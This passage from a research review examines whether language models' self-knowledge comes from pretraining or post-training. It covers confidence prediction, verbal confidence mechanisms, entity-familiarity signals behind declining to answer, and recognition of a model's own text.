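| Maths word problems (GSM8K, in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor's ranking of questions transferred better than the scores themselves. On story completion, the trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to nearly everything. It did respond sensibly to new information, though. It gave an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame a score of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer, although its training questions had come without articles.

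Much of this skill could be knowing which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter base models with different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. They also trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A did (0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's equally well. The model-specific part of the prediction therefore seems real but small.

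Training a whole network doesn't show what the base model could already do, so a prompting experiment in the same paper is more informative. Kadavath and colleagues showed base models one of their own answers and asked whether it was true or false. Without worked examples, the probability of "True" usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples in the prompt, calibration became reasonable, and the answers the largest model rated as probably true were right far more often than its answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that the base model could already distinguish its better answers from its worse ones and needed the examples mainly to learn the probability scale.

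### Correctness and consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what a model learns from such training. They used ten open-weight models, two of them base models, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option, and the models had to predict this accuracy before answering. The test questions came from categories left out of training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

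The correlation between the models' predictions and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it, but the two sets of predictions were elicited differently. Before training, the models had to write a percentage after a plain-text prompt with no worked examples. Afterward, a trained linear readout converted the final layer's activations into a number, with LoRA modules adjusting the network to support it. The increase therefore combines the effect of training the network with that of reading predictions from activations instead of text. Fitting the readout to the unmodified network would have separated the two effects.

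The more important result concerns what the trained predictions follow. Yax and colleagues compared accuracy with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

It is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when a single option gets all the probability. Suppose a model answers three questions with four options each:

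| Question | Probability on its favourite option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 97% on Paris (right) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Capital of Australia | 97% on Sydney (wrong), 1% on Canberra | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Birthplace of an obscure poet | 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy will be least confident about Australia, while one whose confidence tracks its consistency will be as confident about Australia as about France, and least confident about the poet. Consistency is a useful guide to accuracy because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right, but it cannot be used to detect a mistake the model makes consistently.

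On medicine and the academic subjects, the trained predictions mostly tracked consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, they correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high predictions for many questions that it reliably got wrong, and never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test category, multiplication by a single digit, closely resembled the training categories, while academic subjects such as philosophy and physics have less in common. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or academic subjects, their predictions tracked consistency again.

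Consistency tracking therefore generalises better than accuracy tracking, which stays close to the training questions. On the medical and academic questions, the predictions began to follow consistency early in training. They came to match accuracy only later, and did so on the training questions but not the test categories. Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, since the model uses a property of its own state, and accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from the model's past results.

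One objection is that the final layer's activations determine the answer probabilities, so a readout placed there might pick up consistency with almost no further computation. Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the readout halfway up the network. Overall performance fell to 0.55 and most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic disappeared, but consistency tracking survived. An estimate of how consistent the answer will be can thus form well before the output. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration requires a similar estimate, although here too the training may have helped to build it.

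### Two base models and their tuned versions

The ten models include the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. All four received the same plain text without a chat template.

| Average accuracy on the test categories, % (Yax and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B tuned | Qwen3.5-9B base | Qwen3.5-9B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects, 4 options | 47.7 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
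| Academic subjects, 10 options | 29.3 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 38.6 |
| Medicine, 4 options | 45.3 | 58.2 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Arithmetic, 4 options | 34.8 | 50.1 | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| Arithmetic, 10 options | 16.4 | 29.8 | 22.6 | 21.8 |

Training improved the predictions of every model on every dataset, so both base models learned to predict their accuracy without any assistant training. This counts against the strong form of the acquisition hypothesis, which holds that only post-training can supply the necessary mechanisms. The result does not show that base models learn the task as easily or as well as assistants, because the main averages combine eight tuned models with two base models.

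The Qwen3.5 pair is better suited to such a comparison because its two versions differ by less than 3 points on every test. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the tuned model is 12 to 15 points ahead, so any difference in self-prediction might come from ability. That lead is itself hard to interpret, because accuracy here is a probability and post-training tends to sharpen probabilities, which raises the score of a model whose most probable option is usually right.

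Assistant training also seems to have done little to improve the written predictions. The correlation of 0.04 is an average over all ten models and five datasets, with a standard error of 0.01, so the eight tuned models are unlikely to have had a substantial advantage. However, they were tested without the chat format in which they had learned to answer such requests.

### Learning one's level but not one's weaknesses

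If accuracy tracking amounts to learning a track record, a model should learn much the same thing from another model's track record. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested this with models that accept images as well as text. They asked the models to predict how well they would do on whole types of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, before answering any test questions.

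Models predicted their own success poorly without training for it. The 26 open models in this comparison picked the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, while choosing by the other models' average accuracy was right 94% of the time. A model could also estimate its overall score well but be far off on a particular kind of task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and scored 87%, yet it expected to do worst at finding details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%.

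Kim and Moon then trained three open models to predict their accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Training on their own results brought the average prediction to within about 2 points of their actual accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B were trained on a weaker model's results instead, they underestimated their accuracy by 7.5 and 9.1 points. But training on their own results hardly improved the models' ability to tell which kinds of task they were weak at. Given two unfamiliar kinds, they correctly picked the one they would do better on 48 to 68% of the time, compared with 52 to 63% after training on another model's results.

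A signal specific to each model appeared once the model began to answer. Kim and Moon let each model answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probability it gave to its own replies. They then checked whether this average was higher on the kinds of question where the model did better than the other models' results would suggest. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for predictions made in advance and 0.13 for confidence stated right after answering. The differences are modest, but another model's answer probabilities gave a correlation of about zero, so the signal does not simply reflect how hard the questions are. Kim and Moon compared models, not training stages, so their results show a gap between the signal and what models report, but not when in training either arose.

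### How an assistant arrives at the number it states

Assistants could state a confidence before developers trained them specifically to do so. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the numbers written by models trained with RLHF were often better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, estimated from ten samples per question. On trivia, asking for a percentage reduced ChatGPT's calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068 and GPT-4's from 0.078 to 0.024. This mostly corrected the scale of the confidence. Its usefulness for choosing which answers to keep barely changed for ChatGPT, and fell from 0.865 to 0.793 on the paper's measure for Llama-2-70B-Chat. The paper compared Llama-70B before and after RLHF only on its answer probabilities, so it does not show whether the base model could have stated a useful number.

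The model might compute these numbers only when someone asks for them. To test this, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how they are computed, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Because the request comes after the line break, any assessment the model has formed by the line break cannot depend on the request.

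Steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the position just before the rating worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Kumaran and colleagues also copied line-break activations from a question the model was unsure about into one it was sure about. Its stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Blocking the rating position from drawing on the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21%. So in this model, an assessment forms as the answer ends, and a later step retrieves it.

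That assessment contains more than the probability of the answer. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the position from which the model produces the first word of its answer did not change the rating, which also suggests that the model evaluates the finished answer separately. Stated confidence was still slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

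Pretraining could plausibly teach a model to evaluate answers without being asked. In ordinary text, what follows an answer often depends on whether it was right. For example, a teacher may correct a wrong answer, or a forum user may thank someone for a right one. A model that judged the answer would therefore predict the text after it better. However, Kumaran and colleagues did not compare training stages, so post-training could have produced the same evaluation.

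### From activations to words

Small assistants' stated confidence leaves out much of the information in their activations about whether an answer is correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked the tuned Gemma 3 4B to answer trivia questions and give a percentage confidence for each answer. The model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. Probes on its activations scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and position.

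Cacioli then trained the model to close this gap. He sampled ten answers to each question and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, this target depends on correctness, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a target of 5%. His preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was correct. This left almost all the targets high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

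In an exploratory follow-up, he used all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. Shuffling the targets removed the improvement, so the model had learned more than a format. It reported 5% or 95% confidence almost every time, and the answers it gave at those levels were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time. Its AUROC was still below that of the best probe on the original activations, so the training may only have connected existing information about correctness to the model's stated confidence. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, and accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points.

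Another reason for the gap is that some parts of the network raise stated confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for these parts in the tuned 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer with the true one, and selected the cases in which its confidence then dropped sharply. They compared the network's activity on the two versions to identify the connections that raised confidence in the wrong answer. A set of 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, reproduced more than 70% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones in these cases. Removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of it.

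Many of the same components appeared across three sets of questions, mostly in the middle and later layers. Steering the ten most important ones reduced calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. Lower calibration error alone does not show that either model became better at spotting its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues studied only tuned models, but applying their method to the matching base models could show whether post-training created these components.

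Models' habit of stating high confidence also limits what RL can teach them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before any confidence training, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3 7B stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. The researchers then trained the Qwen model with a reward for correct answers minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve.

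The mathematics of RL helps to explain why. For a given context, the training pressure on each possible confidence value is:

pressure on value c = probability of stating c × (expected reward for c − average expected reward)

If a model outputs "20%" only once in a thousand replies, RL does little to reinforce that answer, even when it would be the best one. Wang and colleagues therefore added a round of SFT before RL, with equal numbers of replies at each confidence level. This improved calibration and AUROC under five RL methods. As in Cacioli's experiment, the model needed training examples of low confidence before its low numbers became informative.

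### Signal detection measures

Accuracy complicates any comparison between a base model and its assistant, because a model that knows more may also have errors that are harder to spot. Psychologists face the same problem with people and have adapted signal detection theory, the source of d′, to address it. They calculate meta-d′, the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed match between confidence and correctness, and divide it by the actual d′ to get the M-ratio. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1 means confidence uses all the information available to the decision, while a lower ratio means some of that information is unused.

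*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) originally applied the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) to four models, including the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Cacioli has since abandoned the measure for this purpose because d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, such as "true" and "false", and free-answer trivia questions don't offer one. Treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the alternatives means calculating d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected how much their confidence varied on right and wrong answers.

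The M-ratio remains in use elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' survey presents it as a measure of metacognitive efficiency, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the meta-d′ framework for AI systems whenever possible. This is compatible with Cacioli's objection if the task has two alternatives. But the survey's account of the two Llama models predates Cacioli's current analysis. The survey describes them as almost equally good at the task, while the current analysis puts the tuned model 10.6 points ahead on trivia.

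Cacioli's replacement measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

metacognitive information = mutual information between correctness and confidence ÷ entropy of correctness

If a model gets half its answers right, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each answer is correct. A score of 0.3 means that knowing the model's confidence removes 0.3 bits of that uncertainty. The study measures confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, rather than by what the model says about its confidence.

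| Llama 3 8B at temperature 1 (Cacioli) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, TriviaQA | 47.8% | 58.4% |
| AUROC, TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| Metacognitive information, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.263 |
| Metacognitive information, science questions in TriviaQA | 0.256 | 0.140 |
| Metacognitive information, sports questions in TriviaQA | 0.269 | 0.350 |
| Metacognitive information, Natural Questions | 0.145 | 0.157 |

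The base model did slightly better on TriviaQA, with confidence intervals that just overlap, and the tuned model did slightly better on Natural Questions, another factual dataset. Within TriviaQA, the tuned model was much worse on science and better on sports. The result also depends on temperature. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, the base model's score varied by 0.103 and rose as its accuracy fell, while the tuned model's varied by 0.016. This implies that at temperature 0.3 the base model scored about 0.20, below the tuned model. A likely reason the base model scored higher at temperature 1 is that sampling sometimes produces an improbable answer by chance, and the answer's low probability makes the error easy to detect.

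Scoring errors add uncertainty. Cacioli's earlier automatic scorer often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After correcting this, he withdrew his claim that less accurate models have more informative confidence. The corrected scorer still makes mistakes at rates that differ between models, so small differences between the two Llama versions are weak evidence. The safest reading is that post-training left confidence about as informative overall as before, but changed the subjects on which it is most informative.

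### Separating the inherited signal from the trained report

The consistency signal is the best candidate for something assistants inherit from base models. A base model already has a distribution over possible answers, and the base models in Kadavath et al. could judge their own answers after seeing only examples in a prompt. Consistency tracking also appears early when models learn to predict their accuracy, and it transfers to new subjects, as one would expect if training were using something already present.

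The ability to turn this signal into a useful stated confidence seems to come mostly from training. Ordinary post-training often leaves models bad at this, since assistants report high confidence almost regardless of what their activations contain. The ability to track accuracy also seems to come from training, because it depends on seeing results from similar questions. The two Qwen base models show that a model can learn either ability without already being an assistant, so assistant training does not necessarily create them.

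A direct comparison would start by fitting the same linear readout to a base model and its tuned version, with both networks frozen. If the readout predicted consistency equally well in both, the signal would date from pretraining. The next step would be to ask both models for a written confidence, using worked examples that cover low and high numbers. If the base model used the numbers well after a few examples, it would need only elicitation. If it failed despite a good readout, it would lack either the pathway from the signal to a written number or the ability to follow the task.

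Interventions could help decide between those two explanations. If steering at the line break after an answer also shifted the numbers a base model writes, the step that retrieves the assessment would predate post-training too. If it did not, researchers could copy the tuned model's line-break activations into the base model. If the base model then wrote suitable numbers, it would already have the retrieval step and lack only the assessment.

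## Recognising unfamiliar names and declining to answer

An assistant can decline a question about an obscure basketball player without estimating how likely its answer is to be right, if its activations differ for familiar and unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this difference in base models and used it to make chat models decline or invent answers. They suggest that chat training repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. Later work supports the view that base models already have the familiarity signal, but there is much less support for the view that they already have the pathway from that signal to declining.

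### Finding the directions

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of patterns used, so each pattern, or latent, often matches one recognisable concept. Each latent has a direction in the activations, which researchers can use to steer the model.

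The autoencoders came from training on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 base models. Ferrando and colleagues collected about 7,500 basketball players, 10,900 films, 7,900 cities and 8,400 songs, and had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models complete facts about them, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored every latent at the last token of the name:

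separation = share of known names that activate the latent − share of unknown names that activate it

For latents that mark unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. The selected known-name and unknown-name latents were those that did best on their worst type of entity, so a latent that worked only for films would not be chosen. The best latents were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the unknown-name latent responds to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the known-name latent responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

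Of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name latent was active for 53% in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-name latent was active for 6% and 13%. The latents are therefore informative but miss many cases. They also respond to more than unusual spelling, since their activity was almost uncorrelated with how predictable each token was.

These directions affect how the model recalls facts. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, two heads retrieve facts about a name, such as "NBA" and "Clippers" for Kawhi Leonard, and they attend more to known names. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced this attention even for known names, while steering with the known-name latent increased it. The unknown-name latent had a clear effect in the smaller Gemma model and in Llama,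 but in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model its effect was larger than that of only one of ten random latents. A base model could plausibly use such a signal to control recall, which would help it predict text even if it never wrote "I don't know".

### Steering the chat model

Google had trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions so that it would invent fewer answers. Ferrando and colleagues steered this model with the directions from the base model, applying them at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. When they steered with the unknown-name direction, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined much less often when they removed that direction from everything the network writes into its activations.

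Steering with these directions also changed the model's answers to individual questions. The unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when steered with the known-name direction. Without steering, it said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, was born in Berlin, but with moderate steering towards "unknown" it replied that it lacked access to such information.

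The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name direction did not reduce refusals. The directions also had only a slight effect when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, and the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. The directions therefore had a much stronger effect on whether the model declined than on what it said about its own knowledge.

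### Declining by default

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes how such a signal could prevent invented answers. The researchers broke the model's activations into features, which are similar to latents, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others. They found that declining is the default:

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
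2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" features suppress both groups, and the model answers.

The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised and declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the same model had to complete a sentence about Batkin's sport, without the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. This suggests that post-training created the default of declining, although the study did not examine the base model.

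When the third step misfires, the model can confidently give a false answer. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the answer, so it gave a plausible paper from his field instead of declining. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known entity" features, the model eventually declined.

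The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked often needed much higher activations than the original prompts produced. Not every assistant declines by default, either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 2 2B gave invented answers to about 70% of questions about fictitious entities, while Llama 3.2 1B declined all of them.

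### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact asked for, as the Karpathy error shows. It may know a player's team and birth date but not his birthplace, and Ferrando and colleagues' definition would still count him as known. To predict errors on particular questions, Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for latents linked to uncertainty. The best one in an older Gemma chat model separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

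Small models can recognise names they know little about. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that a probe on a Polish model with 1.5 billion parameters separated famous from fabricated names with a score of about 0.99. A follow-up with a wider range of names, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), found that Qwen3-14B also separated real Polish names from fabricated ones. Yet even for the most popular tenth of the real names, only 16% of its answers were correct.

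In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two recent assistants, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to know a specific person for 14 to 20% of made-up names. These are written answers, so the error could lie in the familiarity signal or in the pathway from that signal to the claim.

### Testing whether the model uses the directions

Steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but strong steering may trigger computation that ordinary text never does. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice the usual size of the activations. Che and Li (2026) repeated this steering in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and its rate of declining rose from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then changed the unknown-name latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the rate by 1.5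 percentage points, which could be chance, while a value beyond its natural range raised it by 12 points.

They also swapped the latents' natural values between matched questions about known and unknown names. If a latent accounted for the whole difference, giving a known name the value from an unknown one would make the model decline as often as it does for the unknown name. They ran the same test on a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names.

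| Share of the difference in declining (Che and Li) | Explained by copying the unknown name's value to a known name | Eliminated by copying the known name's value to an unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Broader direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Broader direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four effects for the single latents was clearly different from zero. The broader directions had larger effects, so familiarity seems to influence whether the model declines, but most of that influence does not pass through the two published latents. In Llama, the unknown name's value was almost enough to make the model decline, but removing it had little effect. Other parts of the network may carry the same information and compensate for its removal.

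The known-name latent also did not account for a difference in Gemma's recall. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the full activations from the common name to the alias recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none of it.

These tests changed one layer at one token, which can understate a direction's role. When Che and Li set a direction for refusing instructions to zero at one place, refusals fell by 5 points, but when they removed it everywhere, refusals fell by 45 points. So the result Ferrando and colleagues got by removing the unknown-name direction throughout the network is still evidence that the chat model uses something along that direction.

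That evidence concerns the chat model. The transfer shows that a direction from the base model can affect the chat model's decision to decline, but it doesn't show that the base model used that direction to monitor its own knowledge. The attention results are suggestive, but they also come from steering. A stronger test would swap naturally occurring values in the base model and measure whether its recall, or its confidence in its answers, changes as expected.

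### What chat training inherited and what it added

The claim that chat training reused an existing mechanism has the most support for the familiarity signal, since Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in base models. Brzezinka's results also suggest that the signal depends on the text a model was trained on. The PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text. In two of them, the correlation between a name's familiarity score and its Wikipedia page views was 0.28 and 0.36, compared with 0.10 and 0.19 in the models they came from. The PLLuM models were also instruction-tuned, but so were the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, none of which scored above 0.11.

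The link between unfamiliarity and declining seems to come largely from post-training, though post-training does not always create it. In Brzezinka's study, all four families of tuned models distinguished real names from fabricated ones, but only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, declined questions spontaneously. Steering that model along a familiarity direction raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered it from 73% to zero for unknown ones.

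Galeone and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B more directly. They used the model's output weights to build an axis that contrasts cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". A higher score means the model is more inclined to begin its answer cautiously. In the base model, real entities scored 23.2 points higher than fictitious ones. Chat training reversed this pattern, and fictitious entities scored 49.8 points higher than real ones in the chat model.

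Galeone and colleagues instead emphasise that the angle between this axis and a second one for refusal words was almost identical in the two models, and they conclude that the geometry dates from pretraining. But both axes come from the output weights alone, so the angle doesn't show how either model responds to an unfamiliar name. The reversal is more relevant, and it is evidence against the strict elicitation hypothesis, which holds that the base model already has the pathway from unfamiliarity to caution.

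In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for other additions by fitting one shared dictionary to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found latents specific to the chat model that respond to false information, and several linked to refusal. Some of these may belong to the new pathway. They also showed that the standard version of this method labels many concepts as new when the base model already has them, so earlier claims about what chat training adds need checking.

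Post-training can also teach a model to decline without relying on the familiarity signal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to the tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which declined 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of that kind named a year. The model declined none of the obscure older questions, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. The date was evidently an important cue, but it does not fully explain which questions the model declined, since it also answered many of the recent ones.

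Kazei also found a direction in the late layers that makes the model's replies open like refusals. Pushing along it changed most openings, but only about a third of the replies went on to decline, the same share as when he forced the opening words. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into invented answers without affecting answers that were already correct. In this model, the direction controls how a reply opens but not the knowledge behind it.

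Developers can choose training examples that tie declining more closely to what a model knows. For Llama 3, Meta generated refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly, so the examples reflected the model's gaps in knowledge rather than a writer's. Kazei found that activations in the tuned Llama 3.2 3B predicted correct answers 21 to 25 points better than the question's wording did, at least twice Qwen's margin. Meta's training may have strengthened both this signal and its link to declining, but Kazei did not test the base model, so the difference could also come from pretraining.

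## Recognising its own text

Pretraining exposes a base model to many facts and names, so it unsurprisingly carries signals about which ones it has learned. But pretraining includes none of the model's own writing, so recognising its own text is a good candidate for an ability that post-training creates. Base models have failed nearly every test of this ability.

Some tests measure whether a model can judge who wrote a finished text. Others measure whether it can detect, partway through a reply, if the words so far are its own or a prefill that someone else inserted. Post-trained models show some of each ability, and the mechanisms seem to differ.

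### Llama 3 8B before and after chat training

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) compared the chat and base versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The models summarised news articles and Wikipedia passages, and continued passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act. Each model then had to pick its own text from a pair written for the same task, where the other text was by a person or another model. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

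At first, the chat model picked its own text over human text in all four datasets, and over other models' text in every dataset but the continuations. But it tended to write more than the other writers, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could hardly tell its own writing from other assistants' writing, though it could still distinguish its own from human writing. It got better at distinguishing human writing in one dataset, because the people there had written more than the model and length had misled it.

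Length may still be a legitimate clue, because a model that can recognise its own tendency to write at length has some self-knowledge. Only the chat model seemed to have this. The base model also responded to length, but it attributed the longer texts to someone else even though its own were longer.

In a harder test, the models saw one text at a time and answered yes or no to whether they had written it. Ackerman and Panickssery counted how often a model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the matching human text. A model biased towards "no" could still score well on this measure, so such a bias does not explain the base model's failure.

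| Own text rated above human text (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN/Daily Mail) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries (BBC) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and extracts from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the chat model's 52.3% on the Wikipedia material could be chance. So the chat model has a real but weak ability to recognise its own text, and the base model shows none.

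The chat model's judgements barely correlated with perplexity, although perplexity would have been a better clue. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict on average, and it is usually lower for the model's own text. Among the continuations, the chat model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been correct almost every time.

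To find out what the model did use, the researchers compared its activations just before it correctly claimed a text with those just before it correctly disowned one. They used the average difference as a steering direction. Adding it at around layer 16 made the model claim any text, including a news report about election lawsuits, and subtracting it made the model disown any text. Neither had much effect on its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. Removing the direction reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%. Adding it only to the words of the text being judged also made the model more likely to claim that text, so the direction affects how the model reads as well as what it answers.

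The texts that most activated this direction were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technically dense. These are roughly the styles that chat training encourages and discourages, which suggests that the model recognises the style it learned in post-training.

The direction was also more active on self-written text in the base model, but its strength there was unrelated to the model's answers, and removing it changed nothing. In the chat model, stronger activity went with a higher probability of claiming the text, although the correlations were small (0.11 to 0.13 in magnitude on the continuations). The researchers had built the direction from the chat model's writing, so in the base model it probably marks assistant-like prose and need not represent anything about the base model itself. The result may therefore not be another case in which the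 base model has a signal and chat training connects it to the answers, although it looks like one.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) found far more information about authorship in the activations than in the chat model's answers. In four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, a simple probe separated each model's short news summaries from human ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This held even when the article was not provided, where perplexity did no better than chance. However, the summaries were compared only with human writing, so the probe may detect AI text in general. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) also attributes models' failures on single texts to a signal that is present internally but not expressed in their answers, and reports that editing their internal representations improved those answers significantly.

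### Choosing the best answer

Other researchers found little or no self-recognition, even in assistants much larger than Llama 3 8B. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions used to verify people's identity. Ten assistants wrote questions whose answers should let them recognise themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each later tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

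No model consistently recognised its own answers. Models tended to pick the stronger model's answer, even when it wasn't their own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The pattern hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, so the models seemed to be choosing the best answer regardless of who wrote it. They did better when their answers contained mannerisms. Llama 3 70B, which often compliments the user, was right 80% of the time when its answer had such a preamble and 67% when it had neither a preamble nor a refusal.

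Davidson and colleagues suggest that preference training causes this. The training repeatedly shows a model alternative replies and rewards it for favouring the better one, so the model may come to treat any high-scoring reply as something it would write. If different companies' human raters have similar tastes, their models would also agree on which answers are best, as these models did. On this account, post-training teaches the model a standard of quality, which it then uses to judge authorship.

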